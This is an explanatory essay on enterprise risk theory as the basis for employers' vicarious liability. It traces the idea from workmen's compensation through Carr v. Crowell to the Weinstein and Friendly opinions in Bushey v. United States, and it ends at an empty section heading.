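# Enterprise risk and the characteristic risks of an activity as the basis of employer liability

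## Employer liability without fault and the enterprise theory before 1967

Enterprise risk theory explains why an employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit, and which wrongs it must pay for. Its central idea is that an activity should bear the losses it characteristically causes. A haulage firm should pay for its drivers' collisions, and perhaps for some of their roadside fights, because putting drivers on the road produces some of both, however carefully the firm chooses its drivers. The theory began with laws on industrial accidents that legislatures in Britain and the United States enacted around 1900. Over the next sixty years, American scholars and judges extended it from injured workers to injured strangers, and courts in the United States and Canada later based tests of employer liability on it.

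A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay damages. Most torts require fault, meaning that the person who did the harm either intended it or was negligent, taking less care than a reasonable person would have. Vicarious liability is an exception that makes one party, usually an employer, liable for another's wrong without any fault of its own. Lawyers also call it *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), and in older cases employers and employees are called masters and servants.

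A parcel company hires a driver with a clean record, trains her and keeps the van's brakes in order. On her round, she glances at her phone and hits a pedestrian. She is negligent and owes him damages, and the company owes him the same damages even though it was not careless. If she had been paying attention and the pedestrian had stepped out without looking, neither she nor the company would owe anything, because vicarious liability does not require the employer to be at fault but does require an employee to have committed a tort.

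### The puzzle of the faultless employer

An employer is liable for an employee's tort only if it was committed within the scope of employment. The English judge Baron Parke explained this limit in 1834, in a case where a cart had run down a pedestrian on a road its driver may have had no work reason to use. Parke said the master would be liable if the men had made a detour to see a friend while on the master's business, but not if the driver was off on a frolic of his own. Lawyers still call this the problem of frolic and detour.

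Deliberate wrongs need a different test, and for most of the twentieth century courts used the purpose test. Under this test, an act is within the scope of employment only if the employee meant, at least in part, to serve the employer. Weinstein (1967), the trial judge in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States*, had to decide whether the Coast Guard should pay for a drydock that a drunken sailor sank. He called the purpose test widely accepted and added that the employee's desire to help could be misguided to any degree.

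Suppose the parcel driver brings a package to a customer who still owes money on it. He refuses to pay, and she hits him to get the money. She is serving the company, though badly, so under the purpose test the company must pay for his broken nose. Now suppose the customer has paid but jeers at her for being late, and she hits him out of anger. She is serving only herself, so under the same test the company owes nothing. The company did not authorize either blow or the glance at the phone. A justification for employer liability must explain why the company should pay for any of these acts and, if it pays for some, why not for all.

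Employer liability is easy to justify when the employer was itself negligent, for example by knowingly hiring an incompetent worker or failing to supply proper equipment. The political theorist Harold Laski (1916), in *The Basis of Vicarious Liability*, set such cases aside and examined the reasons judges and jurists had given for holding employers liable without fault. He found hardly any of them satisfactory. The maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself is true when the employer ordered the act, but it fails in the cases that need explaining. Lord Brougham had reasoned that the employer sets events in motion by hiring someone, but so does a customer who hires an independent contractor, and the law does not ordinarily hold the customer liable for the contractor's torts. The French jurist Pothier thought the rule would make masters choose their servants carefully, yet in the great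 majority of cases nobody had alleged a careless choice. Justice Willes wanted the victim to have a remedy against someone with money, and Laski replied that a law based on that aim would have little to do with justice. Lord Bramwell told a parliamentary committee in 1876 that he had never been able to see why the law should be so. The legal historian Swain (2019), in *A Historical Examination of Vicarious Liability*, still calls the doctrine "curiously unsatisfactory".

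Courts usually relied on the fiction that the employer had given the servant "implied authority" for what he did. Laski pointed out that no bank authorizes its manager to defraud customers. The fiction is even less plausible where the employer had forbidden the act. In the 1860s the London General Omnibus Company gave its drivers printed orders not to interfere with rival buses, a driver disobeyed, and the company was still held liable. Willes, who gave the leading judgment, observed that a company could easily print one order and secretly issue another. The decision fits the purpose test because the driver had been trying to win fares for his employer. It established that disobedience alone does not take an act outside the scope of employment.

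### Workmen's compensation

A better answer drew on ideas from outside tort law. In the nineteenth century, a worker who lost a hand in a machine generally had to prove that the employer was at fault, and usually could not hold the employer liable for a fellow worker's carelessness. Under workmen's compensation acts, the employer, directly or through an insurance fund, paid partial compensation for injuries "arising out of and in the course of" the employment, regardless of fault. "In the course of" refers roughly to the time and place of the injury, while "arising out of" requires that the work had something to do with causing it. Neither requirement depends on what anyone was trying to achieve.

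Many lawyers wanted to treat the workmen's compensation acts as a special case, a sort of compulsory insurance with no bearing on torts. Jeremiah Smith, in *Sequel to Workmen's Compensation Acts* (1914), argued that this would not work. Keating (2001), in *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, traces the enterprise theory to that article, although Smith was a committed defender of fault. Smith took the argument for the acts to be that the owner starts the undertaking for his own benefit and will reap any profit, so he should bear at least part of the damage that happens without anyone's fault. He reasoned that if this is just for workers, it is more plainly just for a passer-by, who has not joined the undertaking and draws no wages from it. A tram passenger's fare goes into the fund that compensates the injured motorman, so an injured passenger can hardly deserve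 less than the motorman does. On this reasoning, either the acts were unjust or the common law of 1900 was wrong in principle.

Jeremiah Smith did not want to rely on vicarious liability to connect the two bodies of law, though it might have seemed the obvious link. He called it a harsh doctrine, doubted that it would ever have prevailed if servants had been as rich as their masters, and warned against extending it by analogy.

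### From the injured worker to the injured stranger

Laski, writing two years later, was more willing to generalize and based the rule on public policy. He argued that business was no longer a private matter, that the public was a silent partner in every enterprise, and that the law made the faultless employer pay because this settled the loss with the least disturbance "in a social distribution of profit and loss". He also cited a passage from Jeremy Bentham on a rather different point, that liability makes the master a domestic magistrate who watches over the conduct of those he must answer for.

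Laski criticized particular decisions but gave no clear rule for where an employer's liability ends. In one case, a milk boy had been hurt in an accident involving a milk cart, and a bystander climbed onto the cart to help the driver take him home. The cart moved off before she was settled and threw her out. The court refused to hold the dairy liable because its driver had no implied authority to accept help. Laski thought the decision inhumane. He accepted that a master should not pay for acts clearly unconnected with the service, but he said little about where the connection ends beyond that the rule must depend on the facts.

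In *Frolic and Detour* (1923), Young B. Smith of Columbia Law School drew a rule for employer liability from workmen's compensation. An injured worker cannot pass on his loss, but an employer can insure, add the premium to the price of its goods, and so spread the loss in small amounts among its customers. Smith argued that the same reasoning covers injuries to outsiders, which are just as inevitable in running an industry, and concluded that the common law had been partly doing for strangers what the new compensation statutes did for workers.

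From this, as Keating sets out, he drew a new test of scope. A court should look first at whether the employer's business contributed to the servant's act, and then at whether the servant's work made such an act probable. Chauffeurs are well known to make short detours for their own purposes while on an errand. Employing chauffeurs is as likely to lead to these detours as to reckless driving, and the enterprise that creates the risk should pay for both. Motive still mattered as evidence, because a servant's private aims may make his act more or less likely, but it no longer decided the case. Later writers call a risk of this kind characteristic of the enterprise, meaning that the activity creates it or raises it above the level found in life generally.

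The power to insure and raise prices is a reason for charging employers with losses, but it does not explain why they should bear only the probable ones, since an employer can insure against improbable torts too. William O. Douglas, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, stressed this gap in the argument. Douglas (1929), in *Vicarious Liability and Administration of Risk I*, imagined a coal merchant who sends a truck to a customer one mile due south and whose driver negligently injures someone. He varied the driver's position and intentions, and compared a version of the purpose test, which also asked whether the driver had strayed unreasonably far, with the "zone of risk" test that he associated with Young B. Smith.

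| The driver at the time of the accident | Purpose and deviation | Zone of risk |
|---|---|---|
| On the direct route, making the delivery | Merchant pays | Merchant pays |
| One block off the route to buy tobacco, meaning to finish the delivery | Merchant pays | Merchant pays |
| At the same spot, but starting a fifty-mile trip of his own | Merchant does not pay | Merchant pays |
| On the direct route, but meaning to drive past the customer to a place fifty miles beyond | Merchant does not pay | Merchant pays |
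| Twenty-five miles past the customer's house | Merchant does not pay | Merchant does not pay |

Douglas measured both tests against four things a business can do about a risk. It can avoid the risk by staying out of the activity, prevent it by taking care, shift it to an insurer, or distribute the cost among its customers. None of the four explained the distinctions in the table. Employers check for disobedient drivers much as they check for careless ones, so prevention gives no reason to separate the last row from the first. Every employer knows that some drivers wander off, and it needs to know no more than that to decide whether to run trucks. A liability policy covers whatever a court orders the employer to pay, so it would cover the last row as soon as courts imposed liability there. Employers can also distribute the cost of rare accidents, which only require a smaller reserve.

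The history was also a problem for the spreading argument. Douglas noted that liability insurance did not arrive until late in the nineteenth century and became widely available only in the twentieth, so for more than a hundred years judges had applied the rules of frolic and detour when there was no standard way to shift the risk. Insurance therefore cannot explain the origin of vicarious liability.

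He did not conclude that employers should pay in all five cases. Some limit on the costs of doing business seemed necessary to him. Firms might be unable to absorb losses beyond a certain point, and the zone of risk might happen to fall near that point, but nobody had the data to tell. He objected that courts argued over labels when the real issue was which costs a business should bear. This is a fair criticism of the spreading rationale, but the zone-of-risk test could still be justified if some other reason supports it.

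### A hammer on a building site

Courts were meanwhile moving away from the employee's purpose as the test of employer liability, and California's went furthest. On 2 February 1944 Enloe, a carpenter employed by the building contractor Crowell, was tacking down a long timber on the second storey of an unfinished building. A subcontractor's floor layer objected that the floors were not finished and threw the timber onto a porch roof. About fifteen minutes later Enloe fetched it and began again. The floor layer kicked it off the building, and Enloe, some fifteen feet away, threw his hammer and hit him on the head, seriously injuring him. The trial judge directed a verdict for Crowell, leaving only Enloe liable.

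Crowell relied on the purpose test, arguing that the throw did not further its interests and that Enloe could not have intended it to. In *Carr v. Wm. C. Crowell Co.* (1946), Justice Roger Traynor, writing for the California Supreme Court, reversed the judgment and held that it was enough if the injury came from a dispute arising out of the employment. He reasoned that Crowell's business required its men to work alongside other people, that somebody might get hurt as a result, and that such injuries "are one of the risks of the enterprise."

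Traynor supported that sentence largely with workmen's compensation law. He adopted Judge Benjamin Cardozo's view that the risks of associating with fellow workers are risks of the employment, and he quoted at length from a federal compensation case on how people bring their tempers and horseplay to work along with their skill. He also relied on his own court's decision a year earlier in *Pacific Employers Ins. Co. v. Industrial Acc. Com.* (Edmonds, 1945), which concerned Lillian Carmel, a hotel bus girl whom two colleagues had injured during horseplay. The floor layer was not Crowell's employee and was suing in tort, so Traynor was applying compensation reasoning to tort law, as Jeremiah Smith had feared would happen.

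The employer is not liable when an employee acts from personal malice that did not arise from the employment. In *Carr*, all the evidence was against such malice, since Enloe had first seen the floor layer the day before, bore him no grudge, and threw the hammer at once, without winding up. *Carr* was therefore an easy case, and it gives little guidance on a quarrel that mixes an old grudge with a dispute about the work. The court endorsed earlier rulings against a power company whose bill collector had struck a customer and a grocery chain whose manager had chased and injured one. In 1947, in *Fields v. Sanders*, it also held an employer liable for a truck driver's attack on a motorist after a collision. By then, a California employer would very probably have been liable for the parcel driver who hits a customer for jeering at her.

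### The inevitable toll and the price of the product

Fowler Harper and Fleming James gave the scholarly version in their treatise *The Law of Torts* (1956). In a passage that Weinstein quotes, they moved the inquiry from the particular act to the whole enterprise, and from what could and should reasonably be avoided to "the more or less inevitable toll of a lawful enterprise." A driver might have avoided any one collision by looking up, but a company that runs a thousand vans for a year can expect some collisions, and on this view their cost should be treated as one of its running costs.

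James had argued for years that tort law should distribute losses widely, and by the 1950s "risk distribution" had become the usual name for the rationale for employer liability without fault. Guido Calabresi found the term uninformative. In *Some Thoughts on Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts* (1961), he wrote that to say risk distribution "is really to say very little", a remark Geistfeld recalls in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*. The term could mean the spreading of losses across society, the effect of liability on how scarce resources are used, or the pursuit of a distribution favoured on other grounds.

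Calabresi's argument about resources depends on prices. If delivering a parcel costs a company $5 in wages, fuel and vans, and causes an average of fifty cents' worth of injury to strangers, the company can charge $5 as long as the strangers bear their own injuries. People will then send parcels that are worth $5.20 to them but cost society $5.50. If the company has to pay for the injuries, its price will rise and people will stop sending those parcels. Economists call this internalization, which means making a party bear the costs its activity imposes on others so that it takes them into account. It reduces accidents even if no driver becomes more careful, because the company makes fewer deliveries.

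Internalization also justifies a limit on liability, which spreading does not. If the law charged the parcel company for injuries unconnected with delivering parcels, the price of delivery would exceed its true cost and people would send too few parcels. As Keating reports, Calabresi could therefore defend both the strictness of the employer's liability and its restriction to the scope of employment. He could also explain why the employer should pay and not only the employee. In principle, a driver facing liability might insure herself or demand higher wages, and the cost would then reach the price. But Calabresi thought that no single employee considers the risk large enough to do either. He offered this as an empirical claim, and it seems plausible.

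If accident costs belong in the price of a product, as Calabresi argued, the costs of careful drivers' accidents belong there too. Yet the employer pays only when an employee has committed a tort. Calabresi attributed this limit to whatever justifies the fault requirement in tort law generally, which his theory did not explain.

### Spreading, preventing and deserving to pay

By this point writers and judges had given three reasons for charging the enterprise: it can spread the loss, it can prevent the loss, and it ought in justice to bear the loss. They seldom kept these reasons apart. Laski moved from the social distribution of loss to Bentham's watchful master without noting the change. In *Carr*, Traynor based liability on the duty of anyone who manages his affairs through others to see that they do third parties no legal wrong. A year later, in *Johnston v. Long*, he wrote that the main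 justification was the employer's power to spread the risk through insurance. In a 1944 opinion on an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, which Rabin (1996) singles out in *Some Thoughts on the Ideology of Enterprise Liability*, he had argued from both insurance and the need to reduce hazards.

Loss spreading is too broad a basis for employer liability because it depends only on how a loss can be financed. If the parcel driver punches a cousin at a wedding, the company's insurer could absorb that loss as easily as any other. Keating notes that the Oregon Supreme Court drew back from the enterprise rationale in a 1965 case on defective goods because it would require strict liability wherever a defendant could distribute the loss. The argument also depends on firms being better able than victims to spread losses, which can change. Rabin observes that this gap narrows somewhat as more people have their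 own health insurance, although that insurance does not cover lost income or pain.

Prevention is a reason to charge the parcel company for accidents that it could make less likely through vetting, training or a less punishing schedule, but not for harm that it cannot reduce. Harper and James wanted the enterprise to pay for what reasonable care would not avoid, so their argument from an inevitable toll supports liability where Bentham's argument from the domestic magistrate does not. Douglas had already identified a case in which prevention and spreading the loss support charging different businesses. A coal merchant with too few trucks hires a truck and driver by the month from a fleet owner, and the driver injures someone. Either business can buy insurance, and the merchant may be better placed to pass the cost on to its customers. But the fleet owner chooses the driver, pays him, can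 dismiss him and maintains the brakes. Courts normally charged the fleet owner, which Douglas thought defensible only if prevention matters more than spreading the loss.

The argument from justice concerns what the enterprise owes to the people it hurts, and depends neither on an insurance market nor on the employer having failed to take a precaution. Jeremiah Smith, who set out the argument without much liking it, saw a difficulty in basing it on the owner's profit, since others also benefit from a business. Keating answers that owners do not bear the whole cost either, because a firm passes much of it on to customers, suppliers and its own workers. Dalley (2011), in *A Theory of Agency Law*, later restated the idea without relying on profit alone, arguing that a person who chooses to do business through others gains the benefits of their reach and must therefore bear the foreseeable consequences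 of using them. On that view, the parcel company is liable to the customer with the broken nose, because it sent the driver to the customer's door, but not to the cousin at the wedding, which it had nothing to do with. The argument still needs a way to tell which quarrels come with the work. Young B. Smith used probability, while Traynor asked whether the quarrel grew out of the job. These tests can give different results, because a dispute may arise entirely from the work and still end in violence that nobody would have thought probable.

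## Bushey v. United States, 1967–1968: the drunken sailor and the drydock

Enloe, the carpenter in *Carr*, was angry about the work when he threw his hammer. Seaman Lane, in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States*, had no quarrel with anyone and was not trying to help his employer, and nobody ever learned his motive. Two federal courts still held his employer liable. Weinstein, who tried the case in 1967, relied on the practical effects of holding employers liable. Judge Henry Friendly, who wrote the appellate opinion in 1968, doubted those effects and relied instead on a sense of fairness that he took to be widely shared. His opinion became the best-known American statement of the idea that an enterprise should be liable for its characteristic accidents, although Weinstein had already warned that such an idea might not determine the outcome of any case.

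### Forty minutes on the Gowanus Canal

On 28 February 1963 the *Tamaroa*, a 210-foot Coast Guard cutter, went into a wooden floating drydock that Ira S. Bushey & Sons operated in the Gowanus Canal in Brooklyn. A floating drydock is a platform with high walls and hollow tanks. The yard floods the tanks to lower the dock beneath a ship, then pumps them out to raise both. The raised cutter rested on blocks, where Bushey's men could remove its drive shaft and repair its hull. Large wheels on the dock's walls controlled the valves that could let water back into the tanks.

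The officers and crew continued to live aboard while they painted the ship and supervised repairs. The contract required Bushey to give them access to the ship at all times, on the understanding that they would not interfere with the work (quoted in Friendly's opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability*). Men returning from leave passed the yard's guard, climbed a ladder to the top of one dock wall and walked along it to a gangway at the ship's stern.

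Lane had an unblemished record and a superior efficiency rating from his captain. He came back shortly after midnight on 14 March after drinking heavily. On his way along the wall he turned three of the wheels about twenty times each. Weinstein noted that this must have taken sustained and deliberate effort. At 12:11 the quartermaster logged him aboard and made a mental note that he was "loose". Lane told an off-duty seaman in the mess hall that he had "turned some valves", but the man took it for a joke. He then tried to tell the seaman on engineering watch, who cut him off and walked away because Lane was drunk.

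At 12:20 a crew member saw water coming into the dock. By 12:30 the ship was leaning, and the officers sounded the alarm and ordered everyone ashore. Someone woke the captain at about 12:35. By 12:40 the ship and dock were leaning more than 20 degrees, and at 12:50 the ship slid off its blocks and fell against the dock wall. Parts of the dock and part of the ship sank. Nobody was hurt.

Bushey claimed $750,000 from the United States for the dock, and the United States claimed twice as much from Bushey for the ship. Lane served a court-martial sentence, left the Coast Guard and disappeared.

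### Weinstein: who can best bear the loss

The United States can be sued for its employees' torts only where a statute permits it. Weinstein and Friendly relied on different statutes, which mattered mainly because Weinstein's choice would have prevented the government from appealing until the damages had been determined. Under either statute, the governing law was federal maritime law, which judges largely made. Weinstein stressed that federal judges had the same creative role in this field as state judges had in theirs, so he did not have to accept the purpose test unchanged.

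Bushey offered three grounds for liability, and two alleged carelessness by people other than Lane. The first was that the seaman on engineering watch should have listened to Lane. Weinstein agreed that the man should have been more alert, but thought he probably would not have traced the trouble in time. The crew did not know exactly what the dock's valves did, and they might have sunk it faster by turning them.

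Bushey also argued that the officers had failed to control their crew. The captain testified that he had given no special instruction to leave the yard's equipment alone, and when Lane arrived visibly drunk, nobody checked whether he had done any damage. Weinstein accepted that the Coast Guard had a duty to take precautions but found it unlikely that any reasonable precaution would have stopped a trained man with a good record. He wrote that the law should not compel officers to "lead sailors back to the ship by the ...", which would demean everyone and might ruin morale. Because neither lapse had legally caused the loss, the claim depended on whether Lane's deliberate act fell within the scope of his employment.

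Under the purpose test, the sailor's act plainly fell outside the scope of his employment. Weinstein thought courts had kept using this test only by straining to find a purpose to serve the employer. In one case, a court held an employer liable even though its towboat captain had announced that he meant to injure another vessel and its tow. Weinstein thought such acts were driven mainly by the employee's "personal psychic needs". He also thought the test no longer fit the reason for employer liability, which, following Young B. Smith and Traynor, he took to be spreading inevitable losses.

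Instead of applying the purpose test, Harper and James and the California court in *Carr* asked whether the employee's conduct could fairly be called a risk of the employer's business. Weinstein preferred this question but found it "not particularly helpful". Whether the employer has assumed the risk of an employee's misconduct, he wrote, "depends upon substantive policy". A court that calls Lane's act a risk of running a cutter has already decided, without giving a reason, that whoever runs the cutter should pay for it. This circularity objection applies to any test that treats "risk of the business" as a question of fact.

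Weinstein therefore argued directly about who should pay. The loss could stay with Bushey, or a court could move it to Lane or to the Coast Guard. Employees can seldom pay, so moving it to Lane would in practice leave it with Bushey. Between the other two, he gave several reasons for choosing the employer:

- The employer selects its workers and may be able to prevent harm through supervision, training, psychological testing and considerate treatment.
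- The employer puts the worker in the place where he can do the harm.
- The victim has little control over someone else's employees. If Bushey had tried to test or exclude its customers' crews, it would have fallen out with their unions and with the customers.
- The employer is usually richer than the victim and can usually insure more cheaply.

Bushey was itself a company with substantial resources, but Weinstein said this was an accident of the case and should not affect the choice of rule.

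Weinstein's argument from supervision is hard to reconcile with his finding that reasonable supervision by the officers would probably not have stopped Lane, and that closer supervision would have been harmful. The argument can be defended only as a claim about employers in general. Employers who know they will pay for acts like Lane's may choose and train people somewhat better, and over many thousands of employees that may prevent some losses, even though it would have changed nothing in Lane's case. Weinstein cited no evidence that employers respond in this way.

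He relied on the arrangement between the parties to apply his conclusion to Lane. The danger that a crew member would somehow damage the yard was "inherent" in that arrangement, and the government could not insist on placing its men where they could do great damage and then disclaim responsibility for what they did. Although Lane's leave had begun the previous afternoon, he had re-entered his employment because he was back alongside his ship and about to board it.

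Weinstein also gave a narrower reason for the same result. Once the quartermaster had logged Lane in, Lane was a crew member with special knowledge of a danger, and anything he did or failed to do was within the scope of his employment. His mumbled confessions were not clear enough to count as a report. He also had to pass the wheels again on his way ashore between 12:30 and 12:40, and he could have saved the ship and the dock by turning them back within a few moments. If this is right, the government was liable for Lane's inaction on board, and the court did not need to decide the question the case is famous for, whether a drunken prank on the dock wall fell within the scope of employment. Friendly later found it unnecessary to consider this narrower ground.

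The government's last argument was that Bushey had been careless, because its fifty-year-old dock had hand-operated valves with no locks. Weinstein disagreed. Only the yard's workers and the crews of ships under repair could reach the valves, and he thought the yard could reasonably assume that trained seamen, who were "not tourists", would leave them alone.

### Friendly: a deeply rooted sentiment

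Friendly upheld the judgment but rejected most of Weinstein's reasoning. The government had relied on the purpose test as stated in the *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, and Friendly agreed with Weinstein that courts had gone to great lengths to satisfy it. He cited *Nelson v. American-West African Line* (1936), in which a drunken boatswain woke a seaman with a blow, ordered him to get to work and then went on fighting. Judge Learned Hand had concluded that the boatswain might have thought he was acting in the ship's interest. Friendly thought it would go too far to find such a purpose in Lane's case. Lane's return to the ship served the Coast Guard, but nobody had suggested how he could have thought that turning the wheels did.

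Friendly then concluded that policy did not justify dropping the test. Calabresi had argued in *The Decision for Accidents* (1965) that activities should bear the cost of the accidents they cause. Drawing on Calabresi, Friendly reasoned that charging an enterprise improves the use of resources only if there is some reason to believe the charge will lead it to consider how to prevent a recurrence. He doubted that it would here, and said the idea that liability would make employers screen their workers more carefully rested on "highly questionable premises".

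The trial record strengthened this doubt by showing that most modern drydocks had automatic locks to prevent unauthorized use of their valves. If dock owners had to bear losses like Bushey's, their insurers might push them to fit such locks, whereas a shipowner held liable had no valves of its own to lock. The economist Ronald Coase had argued in 1960 that parties able to bargain freely will arrive at the cheapest precaution whichever of them is liable. In theory, then, a Coast Guard that had to pay for sunken docks would insist that yards lock their valves. Friendly addressed this argument in a footnote and thought such bargaining unlikely in real life.

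Calabresi's 1961 argument from prices did not depend on new precautions, but it gives little support for liability in Bushey either. The Coast Guard does not sell its patrols, and it would hardly overhaul fewer ships because it was liable for one sunken drydock. A better reply to Friendly is that the yard would keep some incentive to fit locks even if shipowners were liable, because a yard that unreasonably failed to fit them would be at fault and would put its claim at risk. That incentive was weak on these facts, since Weinstein had found nothing unreasonable in Bushey's unlocked valves.

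The remaining policy argument was loss spreading. Friendly conceded that wider liability would often help victims who could not insure, but he answered that a defendant's greater ability to pay does not by itself justify making it responsible. He found policy insufficient to justify wider liability and argued that, even within its traditional limits, employer liability rested less on policy than on a "deeply rooted sentiment" that a business cannot justly disown accidents that "may fairly be said to be characteristic of its activities".

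Measured against that sentiment, the purpose test looked arbitrary. Lane and the boatswain in *Nelson* were both drunken seamen who did harm at their place of work, but the test made the employer liable only for the boatswain. Friendly said this showed an unrealistic attitude to the risks of operating a ship. He cited *Carr* and quoted the passage Traynor had used there about workers bringing their tempers to the job. He also in effect overruled two earlier decisions of his own court that had refused to go beyond *Nelson*.

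### Two kinds of foresight

Friendly restated his conclusion in terms of foreseeability. Following Harper and James, he asked what harm an employer should expect from its long-run activity even after taking every reasonable precaution. In negligence law, a court instead asks what a careful person would have anticipated before acting, and whether the danger was great enough to call for a precaution. Friendly thought his test was closer to the one in the compensation statutes than to the negligence test.

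To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that sixty men live aboard a ship under repair, that each crosses the dock twenty times, and that one crossing in 100,000 ends in serious damage. The chance of serious damage over the 1,200 crossings is about 1.2 per cent. That may well be too small to justify an escort for every sailor, in which case neither the officers nor the yard would be negligent for doing nothing. But a service that docks fifty such ships a year should expect an incident about once every twenty months, and on Friendly's reasoning it should bear the cost.

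The same distinction resolves an apparent contradiction in Weinstein's opinion. He held that Bushey could reasonably assume sailors would leave the valves alone, but also that damage by the crew was a danger inherent in the arrangement. Both can be true if the yard's question was whether to fit locks against an unlikely event and the government's question was what a large number of sailors would eventually do.

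Friendly thought it foreseeable that crew members crossing the dock might do damage, even intentionally, for example by pushing a Bushey employee or kicking property into the water. He added that so many opinions had noted seamen's drinking ashore that he need not cite them. Given these risks, he wrote, "it is immaterial that Lane's precise action was not to be foreseen". Geis, in *Mock Class*, a lesson on the case for prospective law students, points out that foreseeability depends heavily on how generally the harm is described. Almost anyone would foresee some trouble from drunken sailors in a shipyard, though few would foresee a sailor opening three valves and sinking a drydock.

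This is a weakness, because a judge can make almost any event foreseeable by describing it loosely enough. If "damage by an employee" is a sufficient description, every employer should foresee it and the scope of employment has no limit. Friendly needed another way to set the limit, and he used a comparison with ordinary life.

### The bar, the street and the security guard

The government would not have been liable, Friendly wrote, if Lane had "set fire to the bar where he had been imbibing" or "caused an accident on the street while returning to the drydock". He reasoned that an enterprise does not extend to places where the risks its employee creates are no different from those of "the activities of the community in general". Any drunk customer may burn down a bar, whether or not he belongs to the Coast Guard, but hardly anyone except a sailor from the *Tamaroa* would have been on top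 of Bushey's dock wall after midnight.

This comparison makes "characteristic" measurable in principle. The enterprise's contribution is the harm expected with it in operation minus the harm expected without it, and that contribution may be large even when the harm itself is rare. Alan Sykes later based his economic measure, enterprise causation, on the same subtraction.

Friendly took his other example from Weinstein. In it, Lane "recognized the Bushey security guard as his wife's lover and shot him". The shooting happens on the dock during the same walk back to the ship, so time and place cannot distinguish it from what Lane actually did. Friendly put it outside the employment because it came from Lane's domestic life, and because it would have been "the most unlikely happenstance" for the two men to meet on a drydock "rather than at the traditional spot". His reasoning fits the example,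 because a jealous husband is a danger to his wife's lover wherever he finds him, and Lane's job added little to that danger. An objector could say that the job increased the danger by bringing the two men together. Friendly's point about happenstance meets this objection, because overhauling ships does not generally bring men into contact with their wives' lovers.

The bar is harder to exclude than Friendly suggested. He had relied on sailors' drinking to show that Lane's conduct was foreseeable, describing them as seeking "solace for solitude" in the bottle. If shipboard life makes men drink more than other people do, a bar near a naval yard faces a higher risk of fire than it would without the ships, and by Friendly's own comparison the extra fires are characteristic of running ships. The same reasoning applies to drunken accidents on the street. In *Taber v. Maine* (1995), Calabresi,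 by then a judge of the same court, held the government responsible under California law for a drunken sailor's crash on a public road.

*Gordon v. United States* (1960), which both judges cited, causes still more difficulty. A soldier stole grenades from his base and exploded them in a bar while drunk. Weinstein cited the case as authority that the government would not have been liable if Lane had damaged a bar, and Friendly cited it for the same limit. But the soldier had grenades because the army keeps them and employs people who can get at them, so the bar faced a risk very different from those of the community in general. Applied to these facts, Friendly's comparison points towards liability. The place where the harm happened seems to have mattered more to his limit than he acknowledged. His own account of Lane supports this, because he stressed that Lane "had come within the closed-off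 area where his ship lay".

The place might matter because a bar can refuse to serve a drunken sailor, and it takes that risk with all its customers. Bushey could not turn Lane away, because the government had insisted on access for the crew. Both judges mentioned this, and it justifies the result more simply than either judge's theory. But it would not support the general rule, because a pedestrian cannot turn Lane away either, and Friendly would have denied the pedestrian a claim against the government.

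### Whether the sentiment is a reason

Weinstein's objection also applies to Friendly's central sentence, that a business cannot "justly" disclaim accidents that may "fairly" be said to be characteristic of it. A judge must use a sense of fairness to decide which accidents are characteristic, and then treats an accident's being characteristic as the reason it is fair to make the business pay. A judge who thought it unfair to hold the Coast Guard liable could accept the sentence and deny that Lane's act was characteristic.

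The opinion's comparison with the community works better because it gives "characteristic" a meaning that doesn't depend on the verdict. Whether a dock suffers more damage when a crew may cross it at night than when no crew is there is a question of fact, and an insurer could estimate the answer without a view on who should pay.

Friendly offered only the sentiment to connect the fact to the duty to pay. The law professor Gary Schwartz, quoted in Geistfeld's *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine* (2024), objected that the sentiment covers far too much. Cuts are characteristic of selling knives, side effects are characteristic of making prescription drugs, and passenger injuries are characteristic of running buses, yet courts do not automatically make these companies pay. A defender of Friendly can reply that his rule covers only wrongs committed by employees,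 which excludes the customer who cuts a finger while cooking. But the sentiment does not explain that restriction, so it is an incomplete justification for the rule. If Lane had stumbled against a wheel through no fault of his own, the accident would have been just as characteristic of having a crew on the dock, but the government would have owed nothing under the ordinary rule because there would have been no tort.

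Not everyone shares the moral feeling Friendly appealed to. Geistfeld quotes Oliver Wendell Holmes, who assumed in 1891 that "common-sense is opposed to making one man pay for another man's wrong". Holmes allowed an exception where the defendant had induced the wrongdoer to do acts whose natural consequence, in the circumstances known to the defendant, was the wrong or at least some wrong. Friendly's rule might fit that exception if damage is the natural consequence of sending drinking men home across a drydock. Still, both judges appealed to ordinary moral feeling and started from opposite presumptions, so such an appeal cannot settle which presumption is right.

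Friendly's comparison between the boatswain and Lane is a better argument than the sentiment, because it starts from a decision his court had already accepted. If the boatswain's employer must pay for his blows, and the two men differ only in a purpose that Hand had to strain to find, consistency requires Lane's employer to pay for what he did as well. The argument is not circular, but it depends on keeping *Nelson*. Someone who prefers the purpose test can be equally consistent by saying that Hand was wrong and that neither employer should pay. To answer that, Friendly would have to show why employers should pay for violence that serves no purpose of theirs, which is the original question.

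Friendly conceded that his rule lacked sharp contours but wrote that this was "not a fatal objection". He borrowed from a famous 1928 dissent by Judge Andrews the view that such matters come down to fair judgment and practical sense. Some looseness is tolerable in a rule that judges apply case by case. The problem is that Friendly's rule leaves open the baseline, meaning the situation without the activity, against which a court must measure the risk an enterprise adds. For Lane, the baseline could be an empty dock, a dock crossed by sober workers, or a city with its usual number of drunks. He adds a great deal of risk compared with the first two and rather little compared with the third. Accident counts cannot settle which baseline a court should use. Weinstein would have said that the choice is a matter of policy, and Friendly's opinion does not address this narrower point.

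## How American courts have used the characteristic-risk test since 1970

Friendly left judges to decide, case by case, which harms are characteristic of a business. Most later disputes concern deliberate wrongs, because the purpose test already covers most carelessness on the job. Dalley (2002), in *All in a Day's Work*, distinguishes three tests that American courts apply to such wrongs. Some courts use the purpose test. Others ask whether the employment engendered the wrong, as Traynor did in *Carr* when he traced a thrown hammer to a dispute about the work. Still others ask whether the wrong was a risk of the enterprise, as Friendly did in *Bushey*.

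Judges who have given up the purpose test often quote Traynor's question and Friendly's together, as if they were the same. The two questions usually lead to the same result when a quarrel over the job ends in a blow, but they can lead to different results when an employee uses a power or opportunity that came with the job for his own purposes.

### Quarrels that begin with the work

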